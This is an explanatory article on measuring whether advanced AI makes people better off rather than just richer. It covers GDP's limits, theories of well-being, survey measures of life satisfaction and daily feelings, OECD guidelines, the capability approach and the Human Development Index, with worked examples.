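# Measuring whether advanced AI makes people better off, not just richer

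## What is the difference between being richer and being better off?

A country becomes richer when it produces more, and its people become better off when their lives go better. The two usually rise together, but specialists measure them differently. The standard measure of production is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services produced in a country in a year. "Real" GDP adjusts for price changes. Well-being, the usual term for how well a life goes for the person living it, has several rival measures because people disagree about what it consists of. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because most forecasts of what AI will do for people are forecasts of GDP.

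### What GDP counts and what it leaves out

A "final" good is one that somebody buys to use, not to make into something else. A loaf of bread counts, but the baker's flour isn't counted separately because the price of the loaf already includes it. To calculate GDP, statisticians add up household spending, investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. Real GDP divided by population is the usual measure of living standards.

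GDP leaves out much of what makes people better off, mostly because it measures market value. If a father stops paying a nursery and looks after his daughter himself, GDP falls, though the child may be just as well cared for. An hour of leisure adds nothing. A free search engine or chatbot adds little beyond the advertising and subscriptions that pay for it, however much its users would miss it. GDP counts spending on doctors and drugs rather than health itself, so ten extra good years for a pensioner add only what that pensioner buys. The total is also the same whether a thousand people share it or one person gets nearly all of it.

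The United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international rulebook on GDP, keeps unpaid housework and childcare out of its definition of "production". It also recommends measuring them alongside production, since the same work can move in and out of that definition.

Warnings against treating such totals as measures of welfare are about as old as the totals. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette, who wanted more federal spending to end the Depression, got the US Senate to order an estimate of national income because the government had too little data to plan with, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The economist Simon Kuznets ran the study, published as the Bureau of Foreign and Domestic Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32*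 (1934). It measured a close forerunner of GDP that subtracts the wear on machines and buildings. Kuznets left out the services of housewives in some 30 million families, partly because they belonged to family life rather than business, and partly because nobody had a reliable way to value them. He admitted that this omission made the figures a poorer guide in the years he was measuring, when markets were shrinking and families were doing more for themselves.

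Kuznets had two more reasons for caution about welfare in particular. A total does not show who receives the income, and it leaves out "the intensity and unpleasantness of effort" that goes into earning it. He concluded, in a line that became famous, that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". In the same chapter, though, he thought income per head, adjusted for prices, did shed light on changes in economic welfare. He objected to concluding from a 30 percent fall in income that welfare had also fallen by 30 percent.

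### Why economists still use it

GDP is a useful proxy for how well off people are. Countries calculate it by common rules, so we can compare it across borders and decades, and much of what people need, such as food, housing and medical care, has a price. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that countries with higher real GDP per head tend to have longer life expectancy, fewer infant deaths, more schooling, more leisure and higher reported life satisfaction. They also tend to score higher on indices designed to replace GDP. This is partly because those indices often include income, but much of the pattern is causal, since richer societies can afford hospitals and clean water.

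The same article argues that GDP, if anything, understates progress, because the price indices used to calculate real GDP don't account well for vast price drops or new products. For example, it cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the cost of a single calculation fell by a factor of 73 trillion between 1850 and 2006.

All this is good evidence that the kind of growth countries have had so far makes lives better, but weaker evidence that a new kind would. In the economies behind those correlations, most people got their share of growth through wages and tax-funded public services. If AI raised output while wages came to matter less, the correlations might not hold. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026) credits GDP growth with helping to bring longer lives and better schooling, but says that judging AI by GDP alone "would be myopic".

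### Three accounts of a life going well

Whether richer people are better off depends on what "better off" means. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) treats wealth as valuable for what it brings. Philosophers disagree about what it should bring, and three of their answers matter here because each supports a different kind of measurement.

One answer is hedonism, which holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain and nothing else. It fits measures of affect, meaning feelings as people live through them, such as enjoyment, stress or boredom, which researchers record in the moment or for the previous day. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you, for the rest of your life, the perfect illusion of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. Nozick thought that plugging in would be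 a big mistake, and if he was right, something besides experience matters. Hedonists can reply that our aversion to the machine is a useful habit of mind, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* criticizes the quick dismissal of hedonism based on this one thought experiment as bad method, and that criticism seems right.

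Another answer is that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied, meaning they get what they want. This view explains what has gone wrong on the machine, since you wanted to write a novel and have not written one. Economists adopted the view for a more practical reason. Pleasure is hard to observe and to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed, and money can serve as a standard for how strongly people want things. The matching measure is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to have something.

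The theory that people are better off when they get what they want has two weaknesses. First, people can want things that do them no good. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Taking it satisfies a desire each day, but it is hard to see what the addict has gained. Counting only what people would want if they were fully informed helps, but it still implies that a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants only to count blades of grass has the best life she could have by counting them. Second, willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. A banker may offer £1,000 for an evening off, while a cleaner who needs one just as badly can offer £20 at most. Kuznets made a related point in 1934, that the same personal services have a higher market value where there is a rich upper class.

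The third answer is that people are better off when they have more real opportunities, or capabilities. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, whether or not they choose it. Suppose two women spend every evening at home, one because she likes it and the other because no bus runs after six. Their evenings may feel similar, and neither spends anything, but only one of them could go out. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, developed this approach. It is related to objective list theories in philosophy, which hold that things like knowledge and friendship are good for people even apart from pleasure or desire. Critics call such lists elitist. The capability approach is less open to this charge because people remain free to leave an opportunity unused, but somebody still has to decide which opportunities belong on the list.

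Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life, usually given as a number from 0 to 10. It is the most common measure in arguments about income and happiness, but there is no agreement on which of these accounts it belongs to. Many psychologists treat it as a report of contentment, which would put it with good experiences. But a man nursing his dying father may have wretched days and still say that his life is going as it should. If his answer reports a judgement rather than a feeling, it records how far life matches what he wants from it as a whole, and it belongs with preferences. The philosopher L. W. Sumner built a separate theory of well-being on life satisfaction. The man's high score is a bad measurement of his well-being if only good experiences count, but his bad days do not refute it if what counts is his own verdict.

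The choice of measure can also change how countries rank. *How do we measure well-being*, published in The Conversation, presents economists Koen Decancq and Erik Schokkaert's rankings of 18 European countries in 2010 by average income, average life satisfaction, and "equivalent income", a preference-based figure that adjusts income for health, unemployment, safety and the quality of social lives. Norway came first on income and equivalent income but fourth on life satisfaction. Denmark came first on life satisfaction, fourth on equivalent income, and outside the top five on income. These modest differences among rich countries are about what one would expect if GDP is a decent proxy for well-being with real gaps.

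### Why the same money counts for less at the top

Studies that compare income with life satisfaction usually put income on a logarithmic scale, on which equal percentage rises count equally. In its simplest form the relationship is

life satisfaction = a + b × ln(income),

where *a* and *b* are numbers that researchers estimate from survey data and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose an economy consists of two people, one with an income of £20,000 a year and the other with £200,000, and AI adds £20,000 of output. GDP rises by about 9 percent whoever gets the money. If the poorer person gets it, their income doubles and its natural logarithm rises by 0.69, whereas if the richer person gets it, their income rises by a tenth and its logarithm by 0.10. If life satisfaction rises in proportion to the logarithm of income, the £20,000 raises the poorer person's life satisfaction about seven times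 as much as it would the richer person's. The richer person would need an extra £200,000 to get the same increase.

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (2025), the economist Betsey Stevenson reviews the evidence that richer people are more satisfied with their lives. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks generally.) Across countries, she finds a correlation of roughly 0.8 between average life satisfaction in the Gallup World Poll for 2019 to 2021 and the logarithm of GDP per head. Richer people also report higher satisfaction within each of the 25 largest countries, and the slopes are similar. She finds no income at which the gains clearly stop. Economists have disagreed for decades about how far the same holds for a single country as it grows, and Stevenson is part of that debate. She also stresses that the relationship assumes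 other things stay equal, so growth that came with loneliness could leave people worse off.

Meaning, the sense that one's life or activities are worthwhile, follows a different pattern. In Gallup data from 132 countries that Stevenson cites, people in poor nations were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this gap disappeared when they accounted for religiosity, so the data give no reason to think that money destroys meaning, though they do suggest that money alone provides very little of it.

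### How AI could pull income and well-being apart

AI could separate the two in at least four ways, and not all of them are bad news.

The gains from AI may go to few people. An AI model is expensive to build but very cheap to run for one more customer, which favours a handful of large firms. If AI also does work that people now do for pay, a larger share of national income goes to the owners of the machines and a smaller share to workers. Output could then grow fast while most people's incomes, and the life satisfaction they get from income, grew slowly.

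Free services can improve people's lives while adding little to GDP. If someone replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot that helps them just as much, they save the tutor's fee, but GDP no longer counts it. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. The Cato Institute cites estimates that the digital economy generates hundreds of billions of dollars of consumer surplus a year that GDP statistics may miss.

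AI may eliminate jobs or change them. A job gives many people structure, company and an identity as well as a wage, and replacing the lost income doesn't replace the rest. Stevenson notes that washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first led to higher standards, such as whiter whites and more elaborate meals, instead of more free time for housewives. In 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. She expects AI in offices to start the same way, with more deliverables and faster cycles. She also cites research in which lower-income workers reported more purpose after they retired. People with bad jobs might therefore be better off if they lost the work but kept the income.

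Finally, AI may change people's relationships and skills. Americans' average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and most of the drop came before the pandemic. AI did not cause this decline, but the decline shows how much time with friends people can lose while national income grows. Working alone with a machine could further reduce people's contact with others. And once software can produce acceptable work in seconds, people who spent years learning a craft may no longer be respected for it, whatever happens to their pay.

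### The precedent of the Industrial Revolution

Britain went through something similar between 1760 and 1840. In Stevenson's account, output per head rose while real wages stood still or barely moved and labour's share of income fell. Output per head alone would have shown eighty years of progress. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx just as workers were beginning to benefit. Life expectancy and infant mortality in England and Wales broadly stagnated until the 1870s, and death rates in the industrial cities were exceptionally high. A typical person born as the new machines were spreading had finished working before the gains reached people like them.

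The parallel is inexact. Crowding, coal smoke and foul water caused many of the deaths in the cities, and AI has no obvious equivalent. The comparison may also be too optimistic about AI's effect on wages. Steam engines replaced muscle, and over time people found better-paid mental work. AGI might compete for that work too, so the fact that British wages eventually caught up doesn't guarantee that wages would do so again.

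The lag did not have to be long. Parliament's early attempts at reform included the Factory Act of 1833, which banned factory work for children under nine and limited the daily hours of older children. By the early twentieth century, the United States was handling a different upheaval, the shift away from farming, by keeping young people in school longer than comparable countries did. Stevenson points out that families could afford this because the income gains of that period were widely shared.

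## How are life satisfaction and feelings measured?

Researchers measure life satisfaction and feelings mostly by asking people about them. The answers are known as reports of subjective well-being. Some questions are about how satisfied people are with their lives as a whole, and others are about how they felt during a short period, such as a single afternoon. AI could easily change people's answers to one kind of question without changing their answers to the other, so it matters which kind a survey includes.

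### Judging a whole life

Much of the international evidence comes from the Gallup World Poll, a survey that the polling company Gallup runs in most countries. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible life, and to say which step they stand on now. A country's score is the average answer.

Many researchers, including Stevenson, call the ladder score life satisfaction, although the word "satisfaction" isn't in the question. The picture of a ladder may make people think about status. In a 2024 experiment with British adults, August Nilsson and colleagues found that the ladder brought wealth and power to mind more than other wordings did. Part of the link between ladder scores and national income could therefore come from the question itself. Burger, Courchesne and colleagues think wording effects in general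 are likely to be small (*Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, 2026).

The UK's Office for National Statistics asks about satisfaction directly. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) sets out the four questions that the office added to a large household survey in April 2011:

- Life satisfaction: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?"
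- Meaning: to what extent people feel "the things you do in your life are worthwhile".
- Happiness: "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?"
- Anxiety: the same question with "anxious" in place of "happy".

People answer each question on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). A high score is better on the first three questions but worse on the one about anxiety. The office publishes results for each question separately every quarter, which makes sense because a woman with a newborn may find her life worthwhile and still have felt anxious yesterday.

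Large changes in people's circumstances should show up in both the ladder and the satisfaction question. If AI doubled ordinary incomes or put millions of people out of work, the averages would probably move. They probably wouldn't move if a chatbot took over somebody's expense claims, because expense claims are a small part of a life. A falling average also doesn't show what went wrong. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines on these surveys for national statistical offices. *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), part of the latest edition, includes extra questions on satisfaction with particular parts of life, such as one's job, personal relationships and free time. These questions are closer to where AI's effects would begin.

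### Recording feelings through the day

Feelings, or affect, fade quickly from memory, so experience sampling measures them as they occur. A phone prompts people several times a day to record where they are, what they are doing, who they are with and how strongly they feel various emotions. If the prompts come at random moments, the average rating for each emotion estimates its average strength over the day.

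Interrupting people repeatedly to ask how they feel suits the study of AI well, because researchers could compare the same person's feelings while using a chatbot and while doing other things. They would still have to work out whether the chatbot caused any difference, since people may open it because they are bored or lonely. The answers also wouldn't show whether the person thinks the time was well spent. The bigger obstacle is that the interruptions are expensive and tiresome to arrange for a nationally representative sample.

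In 2004, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and colleagues introduced a cheaper substitute, the Day Reconstruction Method. People first answer the questions about life satisfaction, so that thinking about yesterday doesn't affect those answers. Then they divide yesterday into episodes and note when each began and ended, what they were doing, where they were and who they were with. Finally, they rate how strongly they felt each of twelve emotions during each episode, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). The survey takes about an hour.

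Take an invented accounts clerk, Priya, who was awake for 16 hours. To keep the arithmetic short, she rates only four feelings.

| Episode | Hours | Happy | Enjoying it | Frustrated | Worried | Net affect | Unpleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast with her children | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | +3 | No |
| Travel to and from work | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| Work, morning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | +1 | No |
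| Lunch with colleagues | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | +5 | No |
| Work, afternoon | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Cooking and housework | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | +2 | No |
| Evening with a friend | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | +3 | No |

Net affect is the average of her pleasant feelings minus the average of her unpleasant ones. To get her average affect for the day, multiply each episode's net affect by its length, add up the results and divide by the hours she was awake:

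average affect = (3 − 1 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 12) ÷ 16 = 30 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.9

The other common score is the U-index, the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is unpleasant. (The U stands for "unpleasant" or "undesirable".) Priya's frustration was stronger than any of her pleasant feelings during her travel and her afternoon at work:

U-index = (1 + 3) ÷ 16 = 25 percent

Researchers calculate a group's U-index by averaging its members' U-indexes. The two scores can differ, as they do for her afternoon. It counts as unpleasant in the U-index because her frustration (4) was stronger than her happiness (3), but its net affect is positive because she wasn't worried at all.

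Kahneman and Krueger proposed the U-index partly because people use number scales differently. If Priya never gives more than a 5 and her neighbour often gives 6s, their averages are hard to compare. The U-index only requires each of them to use the scale the same way for good and bad feelings. But it doesn't measure intensity, so an irritating hour counts the same as an hour of despair.

Suppose Priya's employer gives her an AI tool that handles the worst of the invoices. Her frustration in the afternoon drops from 4 to 2. But she also gets more work and starts eating lunch alone at her desk, where she feels as she does on an ordinary morning. Her U-index falls from 25 percent to 6 percent, a large improvement. Her average affect slips from 1.9 to 1.8 because her lunch hour has gone from delightful to tolerable, a change the U-index doesn't capture. A researcher who used only one of these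 scores would misjudge the tool's effect on her day.

### Evidence that the answers carry information

Researchers can't check people's answers directly, so they rely on indirect tests. The simplest is to ask the same people again. In a 2008 study, Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the first and second answers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for net affect from a diary of the day. Some of the mismatch reflected real differences between the days, but people's reports of their income or schooling are steadier. One person's answer is therefore a rough guide to that person's well-being, but much of the random error cancels out in an average of thousands.

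People's ratings of their own well-being partly agree with ratings by someone who knows them. Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack pooled 44 samples in 2009 and found an average correlation of 0.42 between the two. This is modest evidence at best that self-ratings are accurate, because a friend may only be repeating what the person tells people.

Predictions of later behaviour are more convincing. According to the OECD, people who are dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to quit, and those dissatisfied with their marriages are more likely to divorce. In a 15-year study of young Australians, those whose reported happiness was one standard deviation above average were 1.5 times as likely to marry in the years that followed. The OECD (2025) also cites evidence that a weaker sense of meaning predicts the onset of chronic illness four years later.

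The links with health are harder to interpret, because poverty, for example, can make people both ill and unhappy. A study of American nuns partly avoids this problem, because the nuns all had similar food, routines and medical care. Researchers scored the emotions in short autobiographies that the nuns had written in 1930, mostly in their early twenties. Those in the top quarter for positive emotion lived about ten years longer, on average, than those in the bottom quarter. This is evidence that feelings matter for health, but it is weaker evidence that a 0 to 10 scale captures them, because the researchers scored autobiographies rather than survey answers.

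In a laboratory experiment, researchers applied the same heat to the lower legs of 17 people and scanned their brains. Those who reported more pain also had more activity in several brain regions, which suggests that their higher ratings at least partly reflected more pain, not just a greater tendency to choose high numbers.

The Day Reconstruction Method also depends on people remembering yesterday accurately instead of guessing. When Kahneman's team tried it on 909 working women in Texas, reported tiredness fell until around noon and then rose. Experience sampling shows the same pattern. Most people would guess that tiredness climbs all day, so the match suggests that the women were remembering how they had felt.

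General opinions about an activity are less trustworthy than diaries. The team asked 252 other women how much they liked 13 activities, and taking care of their children ranked second. In the diaries, it ranked ninth for enjoyment. Socializing after work went from seventh in the general ratings to first in the diaries. The groups were small, but the rankings probably differ because people asked about an activity in general describe what they believe about it, or what they think a good parent should say. Surveys that ask workers whether AI makes their jobs more enjoyable have the same weakness, because the answers may reflect what workers think of AI more than how they felt while using it.

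### What can distort the answers

The order of questions can seriously distort the answers. The economist Angus Deaton found that when Gallup's American poll asked about politics just before the ladder question, the average score fell almost as much as a person's score falls when they lose their job. The order of questions about feelings matters too. In a 2006 telephone survey of 3,982 Americans, happiness averaged 4.35 out of 6 when interviewers asked about it first and 3.99 when they asked about it last. The order made no significant difference to the U-index, because it rarely changed which feeling was strongest.

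The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) recommends putting well-being questions near the start of a survey, after neutral ones such as age, and never straight after questions about income, politics or employment. A survey about AI should therefore ask people how satisfied they are with their lives before it asks whether they might lose their job to AI.

How people take a survey also affects their answers. On average, they report the highest well-being by telephone, lower well-being face to face, and the lowest online, perhaps because they want to seem cheerful to an interviewer. Some studies, though, find the online difference too small to matter. Many statistical offices have moved their surveys online since the pandemic, in the same years that chatbots spread, so an analyst who ignored the switch could mistake its effect for an effect of AI. The OECD asks offices to collect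 enough information to estimate the difference between survey methods and to publish the result.

Passing moods probably distort answers about life satisfaction less than psychologists once thought. In a 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people reported higher life satisfaction on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer first asked about the weather. Later work on much larger samples has not confirmed this. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined the answers of more than a million Americans and found no consistent effect of the weather. Moods do affect answers about how people felt yesterday, but those questions are meant to measure moods.

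Differences in culture and language are a harder problem to fix. In some languages, the European Union's version of the "worthwhile" question sounded like a question about people's achievements, or about whether their actions were futile. People in some cultures are also more willing than people in others to report strong emotions. The OECD suggests subtracting unpleasant feelings from pleasant ones to reduce this difference, since the exaggeration partly cancels out if someone exaggerates both. Burger and colleagues add that progress is about change over time, so a cultural habit that stays the same shouldn't hide it.

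A questionnaire can leave out something people care about. In *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, Smith, Frieling and colleagues (2025) concluded that existing surveys poorly cover calm, quiet feelings and well-being that depends on relationships with others. Evidence that the proposed new questions work is still limited. The poor coverage of relationships makes it harder to study AI companions, whose main effects, good or bad, may well be on relationships.

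### The 2025 changes to the OECD guidelines

For countries that want a short set of questions, the OECD now recommends three, which together take about a minute. The most important is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Another asks how worthwhile people feel the things they do in life are. The third, which is new, asks people to rate their average pain over the past seven days, from none to the worst imaginable, and is meant to cover both emotional and physical pain.

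The OECD replaced the questions on its short list about how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before with a question about pain. It still considers the replaced questions valid and has moved them to an optional set, which now includes a question about calm. It dropped them from the short list because they need large samples, which many countries can't afford. Any one person's previous day may have been unusual, and those differences average out only in a large group. The minimum sample is 2,000 people, and 5,000 would be better.

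This was a sensible way to get more countries to ask the same questions, but it is a loss for research on AI. Pain matters a great deal, but a chatbot is more likely to change how bored, calm or stressed people are. Countries that adopt only the short list will have little data on those feelings. The guidelines offer a way to recover them by adding one question to time-use diaries. People rate each episode from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). The ratings add about five minutes and are enough to calculate a version of the U-index.

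The OECD tells statisticians to report the share of people who answer 4 or less on life satisfaction as well as the average. The average can miss harm to a small group. Suppose AI lowers life satisfaction by half a point for one adult in ten and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The national average falls by 0.05. If answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, that drop is smaller than the average's margin of error, which is roughly 0.09 in a survey of 2,000 people and about 0.06 in a survey of 5,000. The share of low scores might reveal the harm if the people affected were already near the threshold.

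### Different questions, different verdicts

People in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives but less likely to say that their lives have an important purpose. Oishi and Diener traced this gap to religion. Stevenson looked at similar questions, such as whether people had felt proud of something they did, felt bored or done something interesting. The answers had little relationship with GDP per head.

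She also reports a newer test from Japan, where the government began asking people in 2024 to rate their *ikigai* (an everyday word for what makes life worth living) from 0 to 10. Japanese people with higher incomes report more *ikigai*, but the link is much weaker than the one between income and life satisfaction. People with high *ikigai* are far more likely to volunteer and take part in their communities, perhaps because volunteering gives people a purpose, or because people who already have one are keener to volunteer.

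The Japanese and international results are compatible. Religion varies far more between countries than between neighbours in Osaka, so it can hide or reverse the effect of money in the international comparison but not in the Japanese one. In both sets of data, income predicts how satisfied people are better than it predicts whether they find their lives meaningful. Krueger and Schkade found that income was also much more closely related to life satisfaction than to net affect, a measure of daily feelings.

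The choice of question could therefore decide whether AI looks like a success. If AI made a country richer and most people shared in the money, ladder scores would probably show a clear gain. Scores on the "worthwhile" and *ikigai* questions might not change, or might fall if people had lost work or roles that gave them a purpose. Diary results would depend on how people spent the hours that AI had freed.

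Daily feelings alone would be a poor guide to whether people are better off. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), reports that people who lose their jobs become much less satisfied with their lives, while their day-to-day feelings often stay about the same. If AI put a large part of the workforce out of a job, a government that tracked only daily feelings could see almost no change in its figures.

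## What do capability measures catch that reported happiness misses?

Life satisfaction ratings reflect job losses that reports of daily feelings can miss. But both depend on what people expect from life, so someone who has never had much may not feel deprived. Amartya Sen developed the capability approach partly because of this problem. It treats people's feelings as only one part of how well off they are.

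### What people can do with what they have

Sen distinguishes resources, functionings and capabilities. Resources are what a person has, such as money or a phone. Functionings are what a person does and is, such as working as a nurse or being well fed. Capabilities are the functionings within a person's reach, including ones they never take up. A fasting monk and a starving man are alike in one functioning, since neither is eating, but they differ in capability because the monk could choose to eat.

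In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen wrote the relationship in symbols. Slightly simplified, it is

b = f(x),

where *x* is a person's resources, *f* is a way of using them and *b* is the combination of functionings that results. The person's capability is the collection of every *b* they could reach, using any resources they can get and any *f* open to them. Two people with the same resources can have very different capabilities, because they can't use those resources in the same ways. Economists call the reasons for this conversion factors. They may be personal, like poor eyesight, or social, like customs about what girls may do, or they may lie in the surroundings, like bad roads.

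Suppose a charity gives two sixteen-year-olds the same AI tutor. Daniel has his own room and a fast connection, and his parents expect him to go to university. Leila shares a phone with two brothers, the tutor makes mistakes in her first language, and her family wants her to start work next year. With the tutor's help, Daniel can get into an engineering course, while Leila can do a little more algebra. Counting access to AI would show identical gains for both. Leila may well enjoy the tutor more than Daniel does, so her gain could even appear larger than his in a survey of feelings. A second phone, or a grant to replace the wages her family is counting on, might increase her freedom more than a better tutor would.

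AI can also improve the conversion factors. An app that reads a blind man's post aloud can let him manage his own bank account, so the same income gives him more freedom.

### Contentment that comes from low expectations

Sen's best-known evidence against relying on people's own reports is a 1944 survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Among the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen concluded that the widows had learned to expect so little that they didn't think of their condition as bad.

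Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances. This differs from adaptation, in which a change in well-being fades over time, because the widows may never have expected anything better. If Sen is right, satisfaction surveys will understate deprivation most among people who have been deprived longest. Similarly, a young clerk who has only carried out instructions from software might rate the job highly because they have never had one that called for judgement.

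One health survey from a year of catastrophe can't show how common this is. Defenders of happiness data also make a good point when they reply that asking people at least stops experts from deciding for them. Anyone who calls the widows' answers mistaken is claiming to know their lives better than they do, and people who have made such claims about women and the poor have a bad record. Many disabled people report high life satisfaction and resent being told that they have merely lowered their standards.

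The international data also count against the strongest version of Sen's argument. If deprived people fully adjusted their expectations, people in poor countries would report about as much life satisfaction as people in rich ones, and Stevenson's international comparison shows that they don't. Low expectations probably distort the answers of particular groups without making the surveys useless. It makes sense to check reports of contentment against outside facts, such as who is underweight or who can leave the house.

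### Who decides which capabilities count?

Researchers have to choose which capabilities to measure, because people can do countless things and most are trivial. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside Sen, proposed a list of ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. She argues that governments owe every citizen at least a minimum level of each, and that more of one doesn't make up for too little of another.

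Sen has refused to endorse any fixed list of capabilities. He thinks the right selection depends on its purpose, and that citizens should settle it through public discussion, which a philosopher's list would pre-empt. He doesn't object to short lists for limited uses. Nussbaum replies that an approach without a list can't explain why a woman's freedom from assault matters more than a factory owner's freedom to pollute. Public discussion may also go badly if the people taking part have adaptive preferences.

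Nussbaum has the better argument about minimum rights, since a right that every society may renegotiate doesn't protect much. Sen's flexibility is more useful for statistics, because a list drawn up before chatbots existed could easily have left out something they threaten. Nussbaum's list happens to include one such capability, practical reason, by which she means being able to form one's own idea of a good life and think critically about how to live it.

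### The Human Development Index

The most widely used capability statistic, the Human Development Index (HDI), has only three parts. The economist Mahbub ul Haq created it with Sen's help for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which first published it in 1990. Ul Haq wanted a single number because he thought nothing more complicated could compete with national income for attention, though Sen at first thought a single number was too crude.

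The index combines health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a lower and an upper limit for each component and convert a country's figure into a position between them:

index = (actual − lower limit) ÷ (upper limit − lower limit)

UNDP measures income as gross national income (GNI) per head. GNI is GDP plus what residents earn from abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. UNDP adjusts the figure for differences in prices, then takes the natural logarithm of the actual figure and of both limits, reasoning that each extra dollar does less to expand what people can do. The table applies these rules to the American figures in UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025).

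| Component | Lower limit | Upper limit | United States, 2023 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | 79.3 | 0.912 |
| Schooling a child can expect (years) | 0 | 18 | 15.9 | 0.883 |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 | 15 | 13.9 | 0.927 |
| GNI per head (2021 dollars) | 100 | 75,000 | 73,650 | 0.997 |

The two schooling figures average 0.905. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three parts, meaning the cube root of their product:

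HDI = (0.912 × 0.905 × 0.997)^(1/3) ≈ 0.937

(UNDP's published figure, from unrounded data, is 0.938.) A geometric mean penalizes uneven results, so high incomes can't fully make up for short lives in a country's score.

Suppose AI doubles American incomes to $147,300 per head and changes nothing else. The HDI formula treats any income above $75,000 as $75,000, so the income index rises from 0.997 to 1 and the HDI rises by 0.0009. One extra year of life expectancy would add about six times as much. Norway's income was already $112,710 per head, so doubling it would add nothing. Nine countries had incomes above the limit in 2023.

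The limit on income causes this, not the logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.105, to the income index. If Benin's income doubled from $3,806 per head, its HDI would rise from 0.515 to 0.546. Without the limit, doubling American income would raise the American HDI by almost exactly as much, to 0.969.

The choice of $75,000 has a weak basis. According to the 2024 blog post *HDRO removes Kahnemann & Deaton reference after facing criticism*, UNDP's report office used to cite a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton as showing virtually no gain in well-being above that income, and later dropped the reference. Kahneman and Deaton found that higher incomes didn't improve daily feelings but kept improving people's evaluations of their lives. An index meant as an alternative to national income had thus based its income limit on happiness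 data, using only half of the result. The 2025 notes explain what the limit does but not why it is $75,000.

There is still a case for some limit. If extra income makes people in rich countries healthier or better educated, the other two parts of the index should reflect that, and if it doesn't, perhaps it shouldn't count as human development. But both parts are crude measures. The education part counts years of schooling, so an AI tutor that doubled what children learned in a year would not raise the score unless they also stayed in school longer.

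UNDP also publishes a version adjusted for inequality, which matters if the gains from AI go to few people. It reduces each part of the index by

A = 1 − (geometric mean ÷ ordinary mean),

calculated across the population. A is zero when everyone has the same amount and rises with inequality. The adjustment cuts Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437. Imagine a country of two people who earn $50,000 and $150,000. AI then doubles total income and the richer person gets all of the gain. The ordinary income index stays at 1, because average income was already above the limit, but the adjusted one falls from 0.87 to 0.66. Neither person has become poorer. Whether that counts as a decline in human development depends on whether one person's wealth reduces what the other can do, for example by bidding up rents or buying political influence, and the formula simply assumes a loss.

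UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Apart from the pandemic years, this was the slowest progress since the index began. The slowdown coincided with the spread of AI but is weak evidence about AI's effects, because the index includes life expectancy and adults' average schooling, which change slowly whatever happens in technology.

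### Asking people what they are able to do

The HDI describes countries and can't show whether Leila is freer than she was last year. ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published in 2012, can be used on individuals. Health economists use it to judge treatments and care that improve people's lives in ways medical measures overlook. It covers five capabilities, which the researchers drew from interviews with British adults about what mattered to them:

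- feeling settled and secure
- love, friendship and support
- being independent
- achievement and progress
- enjoyment and pleasure

For each one, people choose one of four statements. For independence, these range from being completely independent to being unable to be independent at all. There are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. The researchers surveyed the British public on how much each level of each capability matters, and used the results to convert any set of answers into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability).

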